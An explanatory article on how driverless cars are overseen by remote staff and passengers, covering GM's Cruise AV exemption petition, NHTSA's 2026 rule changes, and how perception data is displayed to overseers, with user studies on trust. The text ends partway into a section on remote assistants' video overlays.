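# Driverless car dashboards and the information shown to human overseers

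## Who watches over a driverless car

A driverless car uses computers and sensors to drive itself, with no human sitting ready to take the wheel. Several companies run such cars as taxis in American cities. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had about 3,000 of them in February 2026 and gave more than 400,000 rides a week, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Nobody in these cars has to watch a speedometer or warning lamps, but people still look after the cars, many from desks in other cities, and depend on the information the cars send them.

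An exchange in Austin, Texas, illustrates the work. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with red lights flashing and two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, while three other cars went past the bus. The Waymo car then sent a question to a person in Novi, Michigan, more than a thousand miles away: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The person replied "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. There was no crash. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes this sequence and counts six vehicles that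 passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles.

The message to Novi was a help request, which the car sends to a person elsewhere to get an answer to a question, a path or an approval. Some requests are more routine. In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the cones at a construction site stand in an odd pattern, and the car sends a question about which lane they close. While it waits, the car still decides for itself whether to drive or stand still, and the person's part is to interpret the scene.

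### What the car does without help

The standard vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineers' association whose definitions both the NTSB and the companies cite. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. That task includes everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the surroundings, recognizing and responding to what is there, planning maneuvers, and signaling to other people with lamps, horn or gestures. Watching the road is therefore part of the task, which is important for the jobs described below. The task does not include choosing the destination or the departure time.

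SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the system steers and controls the speed, but a human driver must watch the road, deal with whatever the system misses and take over at once when necessary. At Level 4 the automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving and handles its own failures without needing human supervision, as long as the car stays within the conditions its maker specified, such as a certain part of a city or kind of weather. Waymo describes its cars as Level 4.

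A car's automation level describes what the manufacturer designed the system to do, and outsiders cannot determine it by testing the car. A car designed for Level 4 therefore counts as Level 4 even during trials, when a person sits in the driver's seat and corrects its mistakes.

A car that handles a failure successfully ends up in a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that it seeks when it cannot or should not continue its trip. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gave an example in early 2026, when it and six other companies answered questions from US senator Edward Markey. In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote that if nobody responds to a truck's help request, the truck would make a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway.

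The definition is less demanding than that example suggests, since a stop in the car's current lane can also qualify. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford's law school published an objection after a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes. The writer wants SAE International to set a minimum requirement for the term. On this view, a car that pauses in a live lane until a remote person answers, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3, where the ADS drives but somebody must stay ready to take over. The dispute is partly about labels, but it also affects how much depends on the remote person. A slow answer means a delay of a few minutes if the car can always get out of the way, but if the car waits in an intersection, it also holds up other people, possibly including an ambulance.

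### The overseers

An overseer here is anyone, in the car or elsewhere, whom the operator expects to notice, judge or respond to what a driverless car is doing. Companies divide these tasks differently and use different job titles, and one person may do several of the tasks.

The safety driver sits in a test vehicle, watches the ADS and takes over when needed. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) describes the control-room jobs as a replacement for this one, so it is a useful basis for comparison. A safety driver sees the street directly, feels the car brake and swerve, has the wheel and pedals within reach, and must respond immediately.

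Passengers have no duties, and at Level 4 they may sleep. They can see the street through the windows and, in many cars, a screen made for riders. They can ask the car to stop, though the ADS may delay stopping, and they can call for help. Tesla's letter to Markey describes a two-way audio link between riders and staff. Passengers belong on the list because they may notice trouble before anyone else, and because some vehicles carry nobody else who could notice it. General Motors planned its Cruise AV, a car with no steering wheel or pedals, for passengers like these.

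A remote assistant, such as the person in Novi, gives the ADS information or advice from elsewhere while the ADS keeps driving. At Waymo, an assistant's workstation (the screens, audio and controls for the job) can show live video from the car's exterior cameras, which the assistant can rewind, and a three-dimensional drawing of what the car has detected. Other companies show their assistants more or less. Motional says in its letter that its assistants receive no pictures or sound from the cabin. Depending on the request, an assistant may answer a question, approve a plan that the ADS has proposed or suggest a path. Waymo says in its letter that assistants answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the ADS resolves most requests before an answer arrives. Neither Waymo nor Zoox, another robotaxi company, relies on remote assistants to prevent collisions.

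Remote driving is a different job, in which a person elsewhere steers, brakes or accelerates the car directly and must respond in real time to images sent over a network. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, singles out Tesla as a company that permits it. Tesla calls it a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. The remote driver can take control only when the car is at or near a standstill, and cannot exceed 10 mph. Waymo says it has never used remote drivers, but it has built a tool that comes fairly close to remote driving. If a car has stopped next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specialist can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, no one had used the tool outside training.

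The fleet monitor watches many cars at once, without watching any of them closely. Wolf and colleagues call this person the fleet manager and say the job includes tracking error messages, battery charge, traffic information and whether each vehicle is running late. The monitor can reroute a car, send it to charge or hand it to a remote assistant, but leaves safety-critical driving decisions to others. Most of this work can wait a little, but Wolf and colleagues expect the monitor to contact the emergency services immediately when a vehicle makes an emergency call. At Zoox, the same staff monitor the fleet and answer the help requests.

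Waymo's Event Response Team, made up of its most senior remote staff, handles crashes. Its members talk to the police and riders, arrange towing, and document the scene from photographs, police reports and sensor logs. Waymo aims to alert an operator to a collision in about 100 milliseconds, and designed the car to pull over whether or not anyone confirms the collision. The steps that follow take longer. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a crash in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026, in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who had entered the road between stopped vehicles near a school. The child reported minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane. A remote assistance agent in Novi then called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it stayed until the police came.

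Some problems need a person at the scene. Field staff can see the car and the street directly, and they can shut a door that a rider left open, drive the car away manually or load it onto a truck. Waymo has told riders on an undated help page that its roadside team will reach a stranded car within a few minutes, but contractors have described slower responses. One tow operator told the Washington Post, in an interview quoted in Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*, that finding the vehicle takes anywhere from ten minutes to an hour because Waymo does not share its exact location.

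### Watching, answering and driving from afar

Public discussion of remote staff tends not to distinguish between watching a car continuously, responding when it sends a question, and driving it from a distance.

Waymo's remote assistants only respond to requests from its cars. The company rejects the comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from beginning to end. Its assistants answer one request, then return to a pool to wait for the next, which will probably come from another car. Yet Waymo also tells riders, on the help page that promises roadside assistance, that it monitors all of its active cars. Both statements can be true, because a person or a program can monitor the fleet's status and notice that a car has stopped moving without ever looking at the road in front of it.

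Watching the road, by contrast, is part of the driving task. SAE International defines remote driving as performing part or all of that task in real time, and remote assistance as advice that responds to an event and leaves the task with the ADS. In the vocabulary of BSI (2023), the British standards body, a person beyond line of sight who monitors the driving environment in order to intervene immediately for safety is already driving remotely, even if that person never touches a steering control. BSI therefore excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance. Wolf and colleagues put a person with only an emergency stop button under "remote intervention", separate from remote driving, but they also treat the role as safety-critical and requiring continuous supervision.

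A practical way to tell the jobs apart is by what could happen if the person looked away for ten seconds. A car with a safety driver or remote driver might hit something, while a car relying on a remote assistant would wait ten seconds longer for an answer or handle the problem without one.

A remote assistant can still contribute to harm. All seven companies told Markey that the ADS makes the final decision and would not follow dangerous advice, but Markey's office cites the Austin bus incident as a reason for doubt. The car in that incident was stopped before the assistant in Novi answered and passed the bus afterward, though the assistant never drove it.

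Whichever job they do, overseers need a grasp of what is happening around the car. Researchers who study how people work with machines call this situation awareness, and commonly divide it into three levels. The Austin street will do as an example:

- Perception is seeing that there is a bus, that its red lights are flashing and that its stop arms are out.
- Comprehension is knowing that these signals mean children are boarding and that traffic in both directions has to wait.
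- Projection is foreseeing that a child may step out in front of the bus within the next few seconds.

Each level depends on the one before it. Knowing Texas law does not help an assistant who cannot make out the lights in a video image, and an assistant who sees them clearly but has never learned what they mean fails at the next level. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain the mistaken "No". Markey's office raised the possibility of a failure at either level, since a slow connection might have delivered an outdated picture and the assistant might not have held a US driver's license.

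Overseers also learn about a situation in different ways. A safety driver has been in the car all along and has watched the situation develop. A remote assistant has no knowledge of the scene when a request arrives and must quickly make sense of it from video, vehicle data and maps. A fleet monitor knows a little about every car, and Wolf and colleagues are unsure whether that is enough for the monitor to order even one car to stop.

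## The dashboard of the 2019 General Motors Cruise AV

In January 2018 General Motors (GM) announced the Cruise AV, a version of its small electric car, the Chevrolet Bolt, without a steering wheel, pedals or gear selector. GM planned to run it as a taxi from 2019. The car was named after Cruise, the self-driving company that GM had bought two years earlier.

In pictures, the interior looked like an ordinary Bolt's, except that the left side of the dashboard mirrored the passenger side, with no speedometer or warning lamps. There was a touchscreen in the middle, and the rearview mirrors were missing. GM planned to give the left front seat the same kind of airbag as the right one. Dan Ammann, then GM's president, said that "a car without a steering wheel can't have a steering wheel airbag". The law firm Foley & Lardner quotes him in its account of the legal problem, which was that US safety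 standards require the missing parts.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes those standards and can grant temporary exemptions from them. On January 11, 2018, GM asked for permission to build up to 2,500 of the cars a year for two years without meeting parts of 16 standards. General Motors' *Safety Petition* (2018) goes through the driver's instruments one at a time and explains where each piece of information would go instead. The car never went into service, so there is no record of how well the planned displays worked for paying passengers.

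### What passengers could see and do

GM planned three tablets, one in the middle of the dashboard for the front seats and one on the back of each front headrest. Passengers could use them to adjust the heating, air conditioning and radio, defrost the windshield, read general information and follow the progress of the ride. The screens would show the destination and the route. They could also show lanes, pedestrians and the path the car planned to take, in a simpler form than on the displays engineers use.

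Customers would call the car with a phone app. Once they were inside, the car would stay in Park until all the doors were closed, every passenger had fastened a seat belt or dismissed the warning on a tablet, and someone had then pressed "Start Ride". The automated driving system also had to have a path ready, and the car's self-checks had to show no fault serious enough to make it stop.

Passengers could press a button to talk to GM's staff. Staff could also call into the car, for example after a crash, when someone broke the rules for opening and closing the doors, or when a passenger left something behind. The cabin had three cameras, but GM meant to use them mainly at the beginning and end of a ride, to check the doors and look for lost property, and not normally during the ride. For most of the trip, staff would therefore have relied on the car's data and what passengers told them, such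 as that they smelled smoke.

Passengers could end a ride early using the tablet or a physical button. The instructions would describe the button as for emergencies, though GM accepted that people might press it for any reason. GM promises in one part of the petition that passengers can end the ride "at any time", but in another it describes a request to pull over at the next safe place. These descriptions are consistent only if the ADS chose where to stop after a passenger pressed the button, rather than stopping immediately. GM saw an advantage in this arrangement because, without a wheel or pedals, passengers could not interfere with the driving, deliberately or by accident.

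### Where the driver's information would go

NHTSA and its predecessors wrote most of the standards assuming that every car has a human driver. Standard 101 covers the dashboard as a whole. It lists controls, telltales and indicators (instruments that show an amount, such as the charge left in a battery), specifies the symbols, words and colors that identify them, and requires that the driver be able to see them. Other standards require additional displays.

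Nine of the 16 standards in the petition concern information for the driver. They are Standard 101 and the standards on the gear display (102), lamps (108), mirrors and backup cameras (111), electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids (126), brakes (135), tire pressure (138), and airbags and seat belts (208 and 226). The other seven refer to parts such as pedals, a gear selector, a steering column or a driver's seat, several of them only in their instructions for testing the car.

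For nearly every display, GM argued that the ADS was the driver and should therefore receive the driver's information, but as data because it could not see a lamp. GM called "exemption" a misnomer because it believed the car would fulfill the purpose of every standard by other means. It relied on two legal grounds for the exemption. The first was that a new safety feature was at least as safe as the standard it replaced. The second, available because the car was electric, was that an exemption would make it easier to develop or evaluate a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety.

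A warning lamp leaves the response to the driver. Without a driver, GM had to decide in advance how the car would respond to each fault, and it sorted the responses into five "response states":

1. For a harmless fault, the car carries on normally until the end of the day or the next restart.
2. For a fault in a safety system that does not affect the car's performance, it finishes the ride with limits on its speed and maneuvers, then goes for repair.
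3. For a fault that makes the car perform worse, it slows gradually, steers to a safe place at the side of the road and stops.
4. If it loses a safety system but no collision is imminent, it slows gradually and stops without changing its steering, for example in its lane.
5. If it loses a safety system and a collision may be imminent, it brakes hard and stops in its lane.

In the last three states, the car also shifts into Park and turns on its hazard lights. States 4 and 5 could leave it stopped in traffic. The writer at Stanford's law school objected to stops like this after the San Francisco power cut.

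The table shows what GM planned for the main items on a driver's dashboard.

| Driver's display | Recipient in the Cruise AV | Response of the car | Information for passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake fault, low brake fluid, low brake pressure | ADS | Pulls over (state 3) | Message that the car cannot finish the ride; call with staff |
| Stability control fault | ADS | Pulls over (state 3) | Same message and call |
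| Low tire pressure | ADS and fleet staff | Finishes the ride or pulls over, depending on the pressure (state 2 or 3) | No telltale; no message specified if the ride continues |
| Airbag fault | ADS and fleet staff | Finishes the ride, then goes for repair (state 2) | Message, with the choice of talking to staff or ending the ride |
| Failed turn signal lamp | ADS | Finishes the ride, then goes for repair (state 2) | None specified |
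| Low driving range | ADS | Finishes the ride, then goes to charge (state 2) | None specified |
| Unfastened seat belt | ADS and passengers | Stays in Park until passengers buckle up or dismiss the warning | Sound and visual warning on the tablets |
| Gear position, parking brake | ADS | Uses the information while driving | None specified |
| Mirrors, backup camera picture | ADS, through its own rear-facing sensors | Uses the information while driving | None specified |

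GM distinguished between telltales that indicate a malfunction and those that only show a status, such as the selected gear. A status requires no response, but the ADS would still receive it. GM omitted a few displays. The car needed no high-beam telltale because it would never use its high beams, since radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, work in the dark. GM marked the speedometer and odometer "not applicable".

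GM argued that cameras, radar and lidar were better than mirrors because they would give the ADS information from all sides of the car at once, whereas a driver has to look away from the road ahead to check a mirror.

Remote staff came third in this scheme, after the ADS and the passengers. GM's operations center would track the location and condition of every car and receive its diagnostic data, including tire pressure and airbag readiness. Staff would use this data mainly to arrange repairs and help passengers, since the car would already have responded to the fault. If the car stopped and requested assistance, for example because it did not recognize the arrangement of cones at a construction site, staff would see video of the street. A trained operator could then allow the car to use the opposite lane, but could not change how it detected or avoided objects.

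### A low brake fluid warning in two cars

In an ordinary car, brake fluid carries pressure from the pedal to the wheels. The level in the reservoir can fall because of a leak or because the brake pads have worn down. When it falls too far, a red warning light comes on in the dashboard.

The standards specify the lamp, but the outcome then depends on the driver, who has to notice it, know what it means and foresee that the brakes may get worse. These are the three levels of situation awareness, applied to the car instead of the street. A cautious driver pulls over, while another drives to a garage or ignores the lamp for a week.

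In the Cruise AV, the computer that controls the brakes would detect low brake fluid during its self-checks. It would report the fault over two separate data networks to the modules that turn the ADS's driving plan into steering and braking commands. The car would enter state 3, slow down, steer to the side of the road, shift into Park and turn on its hazard lights. The passengers would then get a message that the car had malfunctioned and could not finish the ride, and that another vehicle was coming. The car would also start a call with GM's staff, who could explain the situation and answer questions. GM would take the car off the road and inspect it.

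This removes the driver's chance to overlook or postpone the problem, and GM argued more generally that an ADS can enforce maintenance that people put off. It also removes the driver's judgment. The plan calls for the same response to worn pads and a leaking brake line, and a faulty sensor would leave passengers at the roadside. Passengers would learn of the problem only after the car had begun to respond, and GM's description does not require the message to mention brake fluid.

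### Should passengers receive the warnings too?

NHTSA took 14 months to publish the petition for comment. In *General Motors, LLC—Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption* (2019), the agency took no position on whether to grant it, but noted that GM had apparently not yet performed several of the tests it was relying on. The agency also asked the public whether telltales might help keep passengers safe even if the ADS received every warning and responded properly.

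The Center for Auto Safety (2019), a consumer group, asked NHTSA to deny the petition. It argued that passengers need to know the car's condition so that they can decide whether to start the ride, continue or get out. The Center said it would be "deceitful" for GM to carry passengers in a car it knew was less safe than normal without telling them. It also thought the traditional lamps were not enough, because a driverless car can fail in additional ways. It wanted passengers to see whether the main and backup computers were working, whether the necessary communication links were up, and whether there were signs of a cyberattack.

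Some of this criticism overlooked what GM had written. The Center complained that GM's only stated response to an airbag fault was to alert the fleet operator, and that faulty cars might stay in service. GM's technical appendix provides for a message to the passengers, the option of ending the ride, and a repair before the next customer gets in. The Center also wrote that GM did not plan to tell passengers if the primary braking system failed. GM planned a message for brake malfunctions that made the car pull over, but it is less clear whether passengers would be told about a failed brake controller if its backup had taken over.

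The objection is stronger for less serious faults. A car with a soft tire or a broken turn signal could finish its ride, and GM specified no message to the people inside. It is hard to see why an airbag fault should produce a message and a soft tire should not.

There are also reasons not to show passengers everything. Few people could judge what a fault in a backup computer means for a two-mile trip at city speeds, and a red lamp might frighten someone into getting out in traffic. Warnings seem most useful before the ride starts, when a passenger can easily refuse the car. Under GM's plan, a car with a state 3, 4 or 5 fault could not set off, but one with a lesser fault could.

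The Center also had doubts about the stop request. It wanted the request to take priority over every other input to the car and to work despite any fault in the hardware, software or communications. Taken literally, the first demand would let a passenger's request override a maneuver to avoid a crash. The second is more reasonable, since passengers may want the button most when something else has failed. The Center noted that GM had not said whether the button was isolated from the car's main data network.

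The Center replied that drivers use mirrors for more than changing lanes. A driver may see an ambulance coming from behind, or become more alert because somebody behind is driving strangely. The Center wanted statistical evidence that the ADS would respond to such things at least as well as a human driver. It also disputed GM's claim of continuous all-round vision, because lidar and radar scan at intervals, processing takes time, and GM's diagrams showed gaps close to the car, where a small child might stand.

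Another complaint was that GM had not explained how the car would detect that it had been in a collision, or what it would do next. It mentioned calls from staff and assistance after a crash, but gave few details. The question became important in October 2023, when a Cruise car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco.

### What became of the Cruise AV and the Origin

GM had planned to launch the car in 2019, but Cruise postponed the launch that July, saying it needed more testing. NHTSA had still not decided on the petition in December, when its acting administrator, James Owens, said the agency should be able to move forward "soon". The Truth About Cars' *GM Still Pushing Cars Without Steering Wheels, Talking With NHTSA* (2019) took this to mean that a decision would come in 2020.

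Reuters' *Cruise, GM to seek US approval for vehicle with no pedal* (2020) reports that Cruise and GM announced in October 2020 that they would withdraw the petition and seek approval for a different vehicle, the Cruise Origin. By then NHTSA had held the petition for 33 months without deciding on it. The Origin had two long seats and, like the Cruise AV, no steering wheel or pedals.

GM filed the Origin petition in February 2022. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International (2022) quoted a Cruise statement that called the filing a signal that the companies were ready to build and deploy the vehicle. That month Cruise also opened its driverless rides in San Francisco to the public, using Bolts that still had steering wheels. The Bolts did not need a petition, because the existing standards do not prevent a company from building a car that either an ADS or a human can drive.

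In July, NHTSA (2022) asked for comments on a new petition for the Origin. The petition covered parts of six standards, including those on the gear display and windshield wipers, compared with 16 in the 2018 petition.

The agency never granted it. Cruise stopped its driverless service after the October 2023 crash. In July 2024 GM shelved the Origin, citing uncertainty about how regulators would treat its unusual design, and in December 2024 it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

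NHTSA granted Zoox the first exemption for a commercial robotaxi on July 30, 2026, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). The exemption covers parts of eight standards, including those on rear visibility and brakes. One of NHTSA's conditions lets the agency issue authorizations for Zoox's operations and expand them as the technology matures.

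### Telltales without a driver in 2026

An exemption helps only the company that receives it. NHTSA is also changing the standards themselves, one at a time, and its proposals make a distinction similar to GM's between a status and a malfunction.

The gear display shows the transmission's status. In March 2026, NHTSA proposed in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Modernization of FMVSS No. 102* to stop requiring it in cars that have an ADS and no manual driving controls. The agency reasoned that removing the display would not affect safety in these cars because it exists to help a person drive. NHTSA (2026) applied similar reasoning to windshield wipers and defrosters, which manufacturers could still choose to install. That proposal could affect passengers who oversee the car, since they see less of the street through a wet or misted windshield.

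On June 26, 2026, NHTSA proposed exempting cars without manual controls from the brake pedal requirement while still requiring a telltale that warns of brake malfunctions. The driver must currently be able to see this telltale, but in a car with no driver it would have to be visible from every seat, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The proposal would also drop the parking brake telltale in these cars, because the ADS controls and monitors the parking brake.

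NHTSA has moved toward the Center's position on brakes. GM planned to send the brake fluid signal to the ADS and give passengers a more general message. Under NHTSA's proposal, passengers would see a brake warning directly, but the lamp would be of limited use to those who did not know how to stop the car or reach its staff.

A proposal on the lamps standard was open for comment until November 25, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Tweaks Rules So Robo-Cars Can Skip Driver-Side Labels*. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* identifies two other obstacles, the illuminated indicators in Standard 101 and the mirrors and backup camera in Standard 111.

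Congress could settle many of these questions with the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in the House of Representatives. According to Sidley, the bill would stop NHTSA from requiring manual controls and "equipment intended only to support a human driver" in cars that only an ADS can drive. That would probably include a speedometer, but it might not include a brake telltale visible from every seat, because the telltale's purpose would be to inform the passengers.

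## How the car's view of the road is turned into a display

Warning lamps show the car's condition, but an overseer also needs information about the street to judge how the car is behaving in traffic. A screen can show the street as video from the car's cameras or as a drawing based on the world model, the car's internal record of the objects around it, where they are and where the software expects them to go. General Motors planned a simple drawing for passengers in the Cruise AV, and Waymo's remote assistants have both a drawing and video.

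A drawing is usually easier to take in than video, but it repeats the car's mistakes. If the software has not detected a person on the road, the overseer will not see that person in the drawing. Video can reveal the mistake if the picture is clear and the overseer has enough time to study it.

### From sensors to screen

The car's cameras record color images, and its lidar produces a point cloud, a set of thousands of dots marking where its laser light hit something. Software finds objects in the images and point cloud, puts a box around each one and gives it a label such as "pedestrian" or "vehicle".

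A program called a tracker links the boxes from one moment to the next, so the software can estimate each object's speed and direction and predict where it will go. The part of the ADS called the planner then compares possible paths for the car and picks one. Some newer systems use a single large neural network for most of this work. Developers can still make such a network produce boxes for a display, but the boxes may not show everything that influenced the driving.

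Each of these layers can appear on a screen, alone or on top of another.

| Layer | What an overseer can learn from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Camera video | What things look like, including gestures, signs and unusual objects | Exact distances; which objects the software has detected |
| Lidar points | Shapes and distances, even in the dark | Colors, writing and most clues to what an object is |
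| Boxes and labels | Which objects the car has detected and how it classifies them | Missed objects, confidence scores and other possible labels |
| Tracks | How fast and in which direction objects are moving | How long ago the detector last found the object |
| Predicted paths | Where the software expects other road users to go | Less likely movements, such as a sudden turn |
| Planned path | What the car intends to do next | The alternatives it rejected, and why |
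| Vehicle health | Faults, sensor condition and whether the ADS is driving | Mistakes by software that is working normally |

Many of the gaps in the display are objects with low confidence scores. The detector gives each possible object a score, and the software ignores any that fall below a cutoff chosen by developers. If the cutoff is 0.5, a shape that scores 0.45 as a pedestrian is not drawn, and the screen shows empty pavement in its place. Designers have to leave out most low-scoring objects because showing them all would cover the screen with false alarms.

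Trackers cause a different problem, because a box can stay on the screen after the detector has stopped finding the object. This is often useful, for example when a cyclist passes behind a pole. But *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle and the tracker drops the vehicle after nine missed detections in a row. Five more misses lead to a crash. During the first eight misses, a display of tracked objects could show a steady box around a vehicle the detector was missing. Once the tracker drops an object, its box disappears even if the object is still there. In October 2023, a Cruise car lost track of a pedestrian.

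The health layer can show an overseer when to be careful with the other layers. *Teleoperation for Highly Automated Vehicles* describes a research workstation by Nick and Deml with a dashboard that shows vehicle information, sensor quality and the automation mode. A low-quality reading for the left camera would be a reason to doubt a display that shows the left lane as empty. A good reading is less informative, because software can miss a person even in a sharp image.

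### Webviz and the Autonomous Visualization System

Companies publish little about their internal displays, but two tools from 2019 show how engineers have combined the layers. Uber released its Autonomous Visualization System (AVS) in February, when it still had a self-driving unit (Uber, 2019). Design News (2019) reported the release of Cruise's Webviz in June.

AVS has two main parts. The first, XVIZ, is a data format that divides the car's information into streams, such as point clouds, camera images, object boundaries, speed and planned paths, and records the time of every update. The second, streetscape.gl, is a set of software components that draws the streams in a web browser, where a viewer can switch them on and off.

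The times matter because a box and a video image from different moments do not line up. If the box around a cyclist riding at 5 meters per second is half a second older than the image, it will be 2.5 meters out of place. A viewer could easily mistake this for a detection error.

Webviz also ran in a browser. According to Cruise, users could open a recording or connect to a live robot or a simulation, and arrange panels to suit their task. The release announcement, *Webviz*, lists panels, equivalent to existing robotics tools, for three-dimensional scenes, camera images, graphs, component status, raw messages and logs. An engineer could therefore view a detected object beside the camera image it came from and any faults recorded at the time. VentureBeat reported that nearly a thousand Cruise engineers used the tool every month.

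Engineers could pause a recording at a puzzling moment and compare the box with the picture for as long as they liked. Uber also named remote assistance as a use for AVS, but a remote assistant cannot work this way because a car is waiting in traffic.

Both tools have since lost their original backers. Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora in early 2021, and GM later stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. Foxglove, which now does much of what both tools did, started as a modified copy of Webviz, according to the ROS Wiki, a reference site for robotics software. Foxglove says that Cruise had focused Webviz on driving and tied its open-source parts closely to private ones, leaving many outside users with unresolved bugs and requests. Foxglove is describing a rival product, but its account does explain why a general robotics tool might have outlived one made for Cruise's cars.

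### A person missing from the drawing

Suppose a driverless car has stopped behind a delivery van that is blocking its lane. The car proposes to pass on the left and asks a remote assistant to approve. The drawing shows a box around the van, another around a distant oncoming cyclist, and a green path that passes close to the van. A courier is standing behind the van's open left rear door, with only two legs and an arm visible. The detector gave this shape a score of 0.3 as a pedestrian, below the cutoff of 0.5, so the drawing does not show the courier.

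Every later layer repeats the omission. The courier has no track and no predicted path, so the planner leaves no extra room, and the green path goes through the spot where the courier is about to step. The drawing looks correct even to an assistant who compares the path with the boxes, because both come from the same world model.

On video, the assistant could notice two legs below the van's open door, though this takes some effort because the legs fill a small part of the picture and the assistant has only just started watching. An assistant who knows how deliveries work might refuse the path even without seeing the legs, since an open van door suggests that somebody is nearby.

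If the assistant's screen showed the boxes on top of the video, the undetected courier would appear as a pair of legs without a box. But the boxes might also draw attention to the van and the cyclist, making the legs easier to overlook. Once the car starts moving and gets a better angle, it could still detect the courier, but the assistant should not count on that.

Similar mistakes occur with real recordings. In *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), a research system processed scenes from public driving datasets. In one scene it missed a car parked partly in its lane, with a person at the open trunk, and planned to keep its speed. The system then looked more closely at parts of the image where an undetected object would have changed its plan, found the car, and slowed down. In another scene it planned to brake hard because it had put one oversized box around several distant vehicles. A display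 drawn at that moment would have shown a large obstacle that did not exist.

Video also has weaknesses. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) notes that remote operators see the street only through sensors, data transmission and a screen. It cites a 2001 experiment by Darken and colleagues in which people watching a video feed did poorly at identifying objects and staying oriented. A camera can also be dirty or dazzled by the sun, and at night lidar may detect a pedestrian who isn't visible in the video. An overseer therefore can't assume the video is right when it disagrees with the drawing.

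### Experiments with people in the car

Few experiments have tested whether people notice that an object is missing from a display. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) did so in *From Awareness to Intent*. Forty-eight drivers supervised a simulated Level 2 car, which they had to be ready to take over. Six times, the car failed to respond to a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and gave no warning. A quarter of the drivers had no extra display. The others saw boxes around detected objects, the car's planned path or both, projected onto their view of the road. During a failure, the box around the hazard was missing, the planned path ran into the hazard, or both.

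Compared with no display, boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own situation awareness by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. The planned path raised trust by about 16 points, and the combined display raised it by 21, with individual ratings ranging from 0 to 91. Drivers gave these ratings right after the car had failed to respond to a hazard, so it is doubtful whether the extra trust was a good thing. Drivers also rated their awareness lower with the combined display than with boxes alone, perhaps because the view was too cluttered.

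Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events that Wang and colleagues analyzed. None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. A further analysis suggested that the displays helped indirectly by improving awareness, since more aware drivers took over more often. This is plausible, but drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had gone. Only 12 drivers used each display, and all the drivers had practiced with a similar failure beforehand.

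Drawing a box around an object on the display may help more with some objects than with others. In *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested 20 people in a simulator with possible hazards highlighted. The effect on awareness varied with the amount of traffic and the object's type and location.

Other studies have looked mainly at how displays affect passengers' opinions of the car. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) showed 216 people a video of a drive through Ulm, Germany, in an online study. Different groups saw the detected objects, predictions about other road users, the car's planned path, a combination of these, or none. Neural networks produced the detections and the predictions about pedestrians,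 so participants could see the networks' real errors.

Participants liked the predictions least, and people who disliked a display also thought less of the car's abilities. An awkward drawing can apparently make a car seem less capable than it is, and an attractive one might make it seem more capable than it is. The researchers also found signs that participants trusted the car too much.

Visible errors do not necessarily reduce trust. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) had 50 people watch drives with imperfect detections and predictions twice a day for three days. The inconsistent treatment of pedestrians bothered some participants, yet trust and perceived safety rose. The study compared the same people over time, so the ratings may have risen because participants got used to the rides. Jansen and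 colleagues also report that earlier work by Woide and colleagues found that a display of detected vehicles builds trust only when people can check it against the real road.

Designers can also show how uncertain the car is, but experiments have found different effects. Colley and colleagues describe an experiment by Beller and colleagues in which a simple humanlike symbol for uncertainty increased awareness and trust. In another, by Helldin and colleagues, bars showing how well the car could cope made drivers trust it less and take control sooner. If a car is about to fail, reacting sooner is probably worth the loss of trust.

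Color may work better than other ways of marking uncertainty, according to two online studies with 280 and 238 participants by Rixen, Belz, Rukzio and colleagues (2023). In these studies, showing the car's planned path increased trust, while showing other road users' predicted paths made people feel safer. None of these methods can mark a person the software has not detected, so a car could show high confidence in every box on the screen and still have missed a courier behind a van door.

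### Boxes on a remote assistant's video

A remote assistant cannot check a display by looking out of the windshield, so researchers at the German Aerospace Center and their colleagues have tested the effects of overlaying sensor data on the assistant's video.

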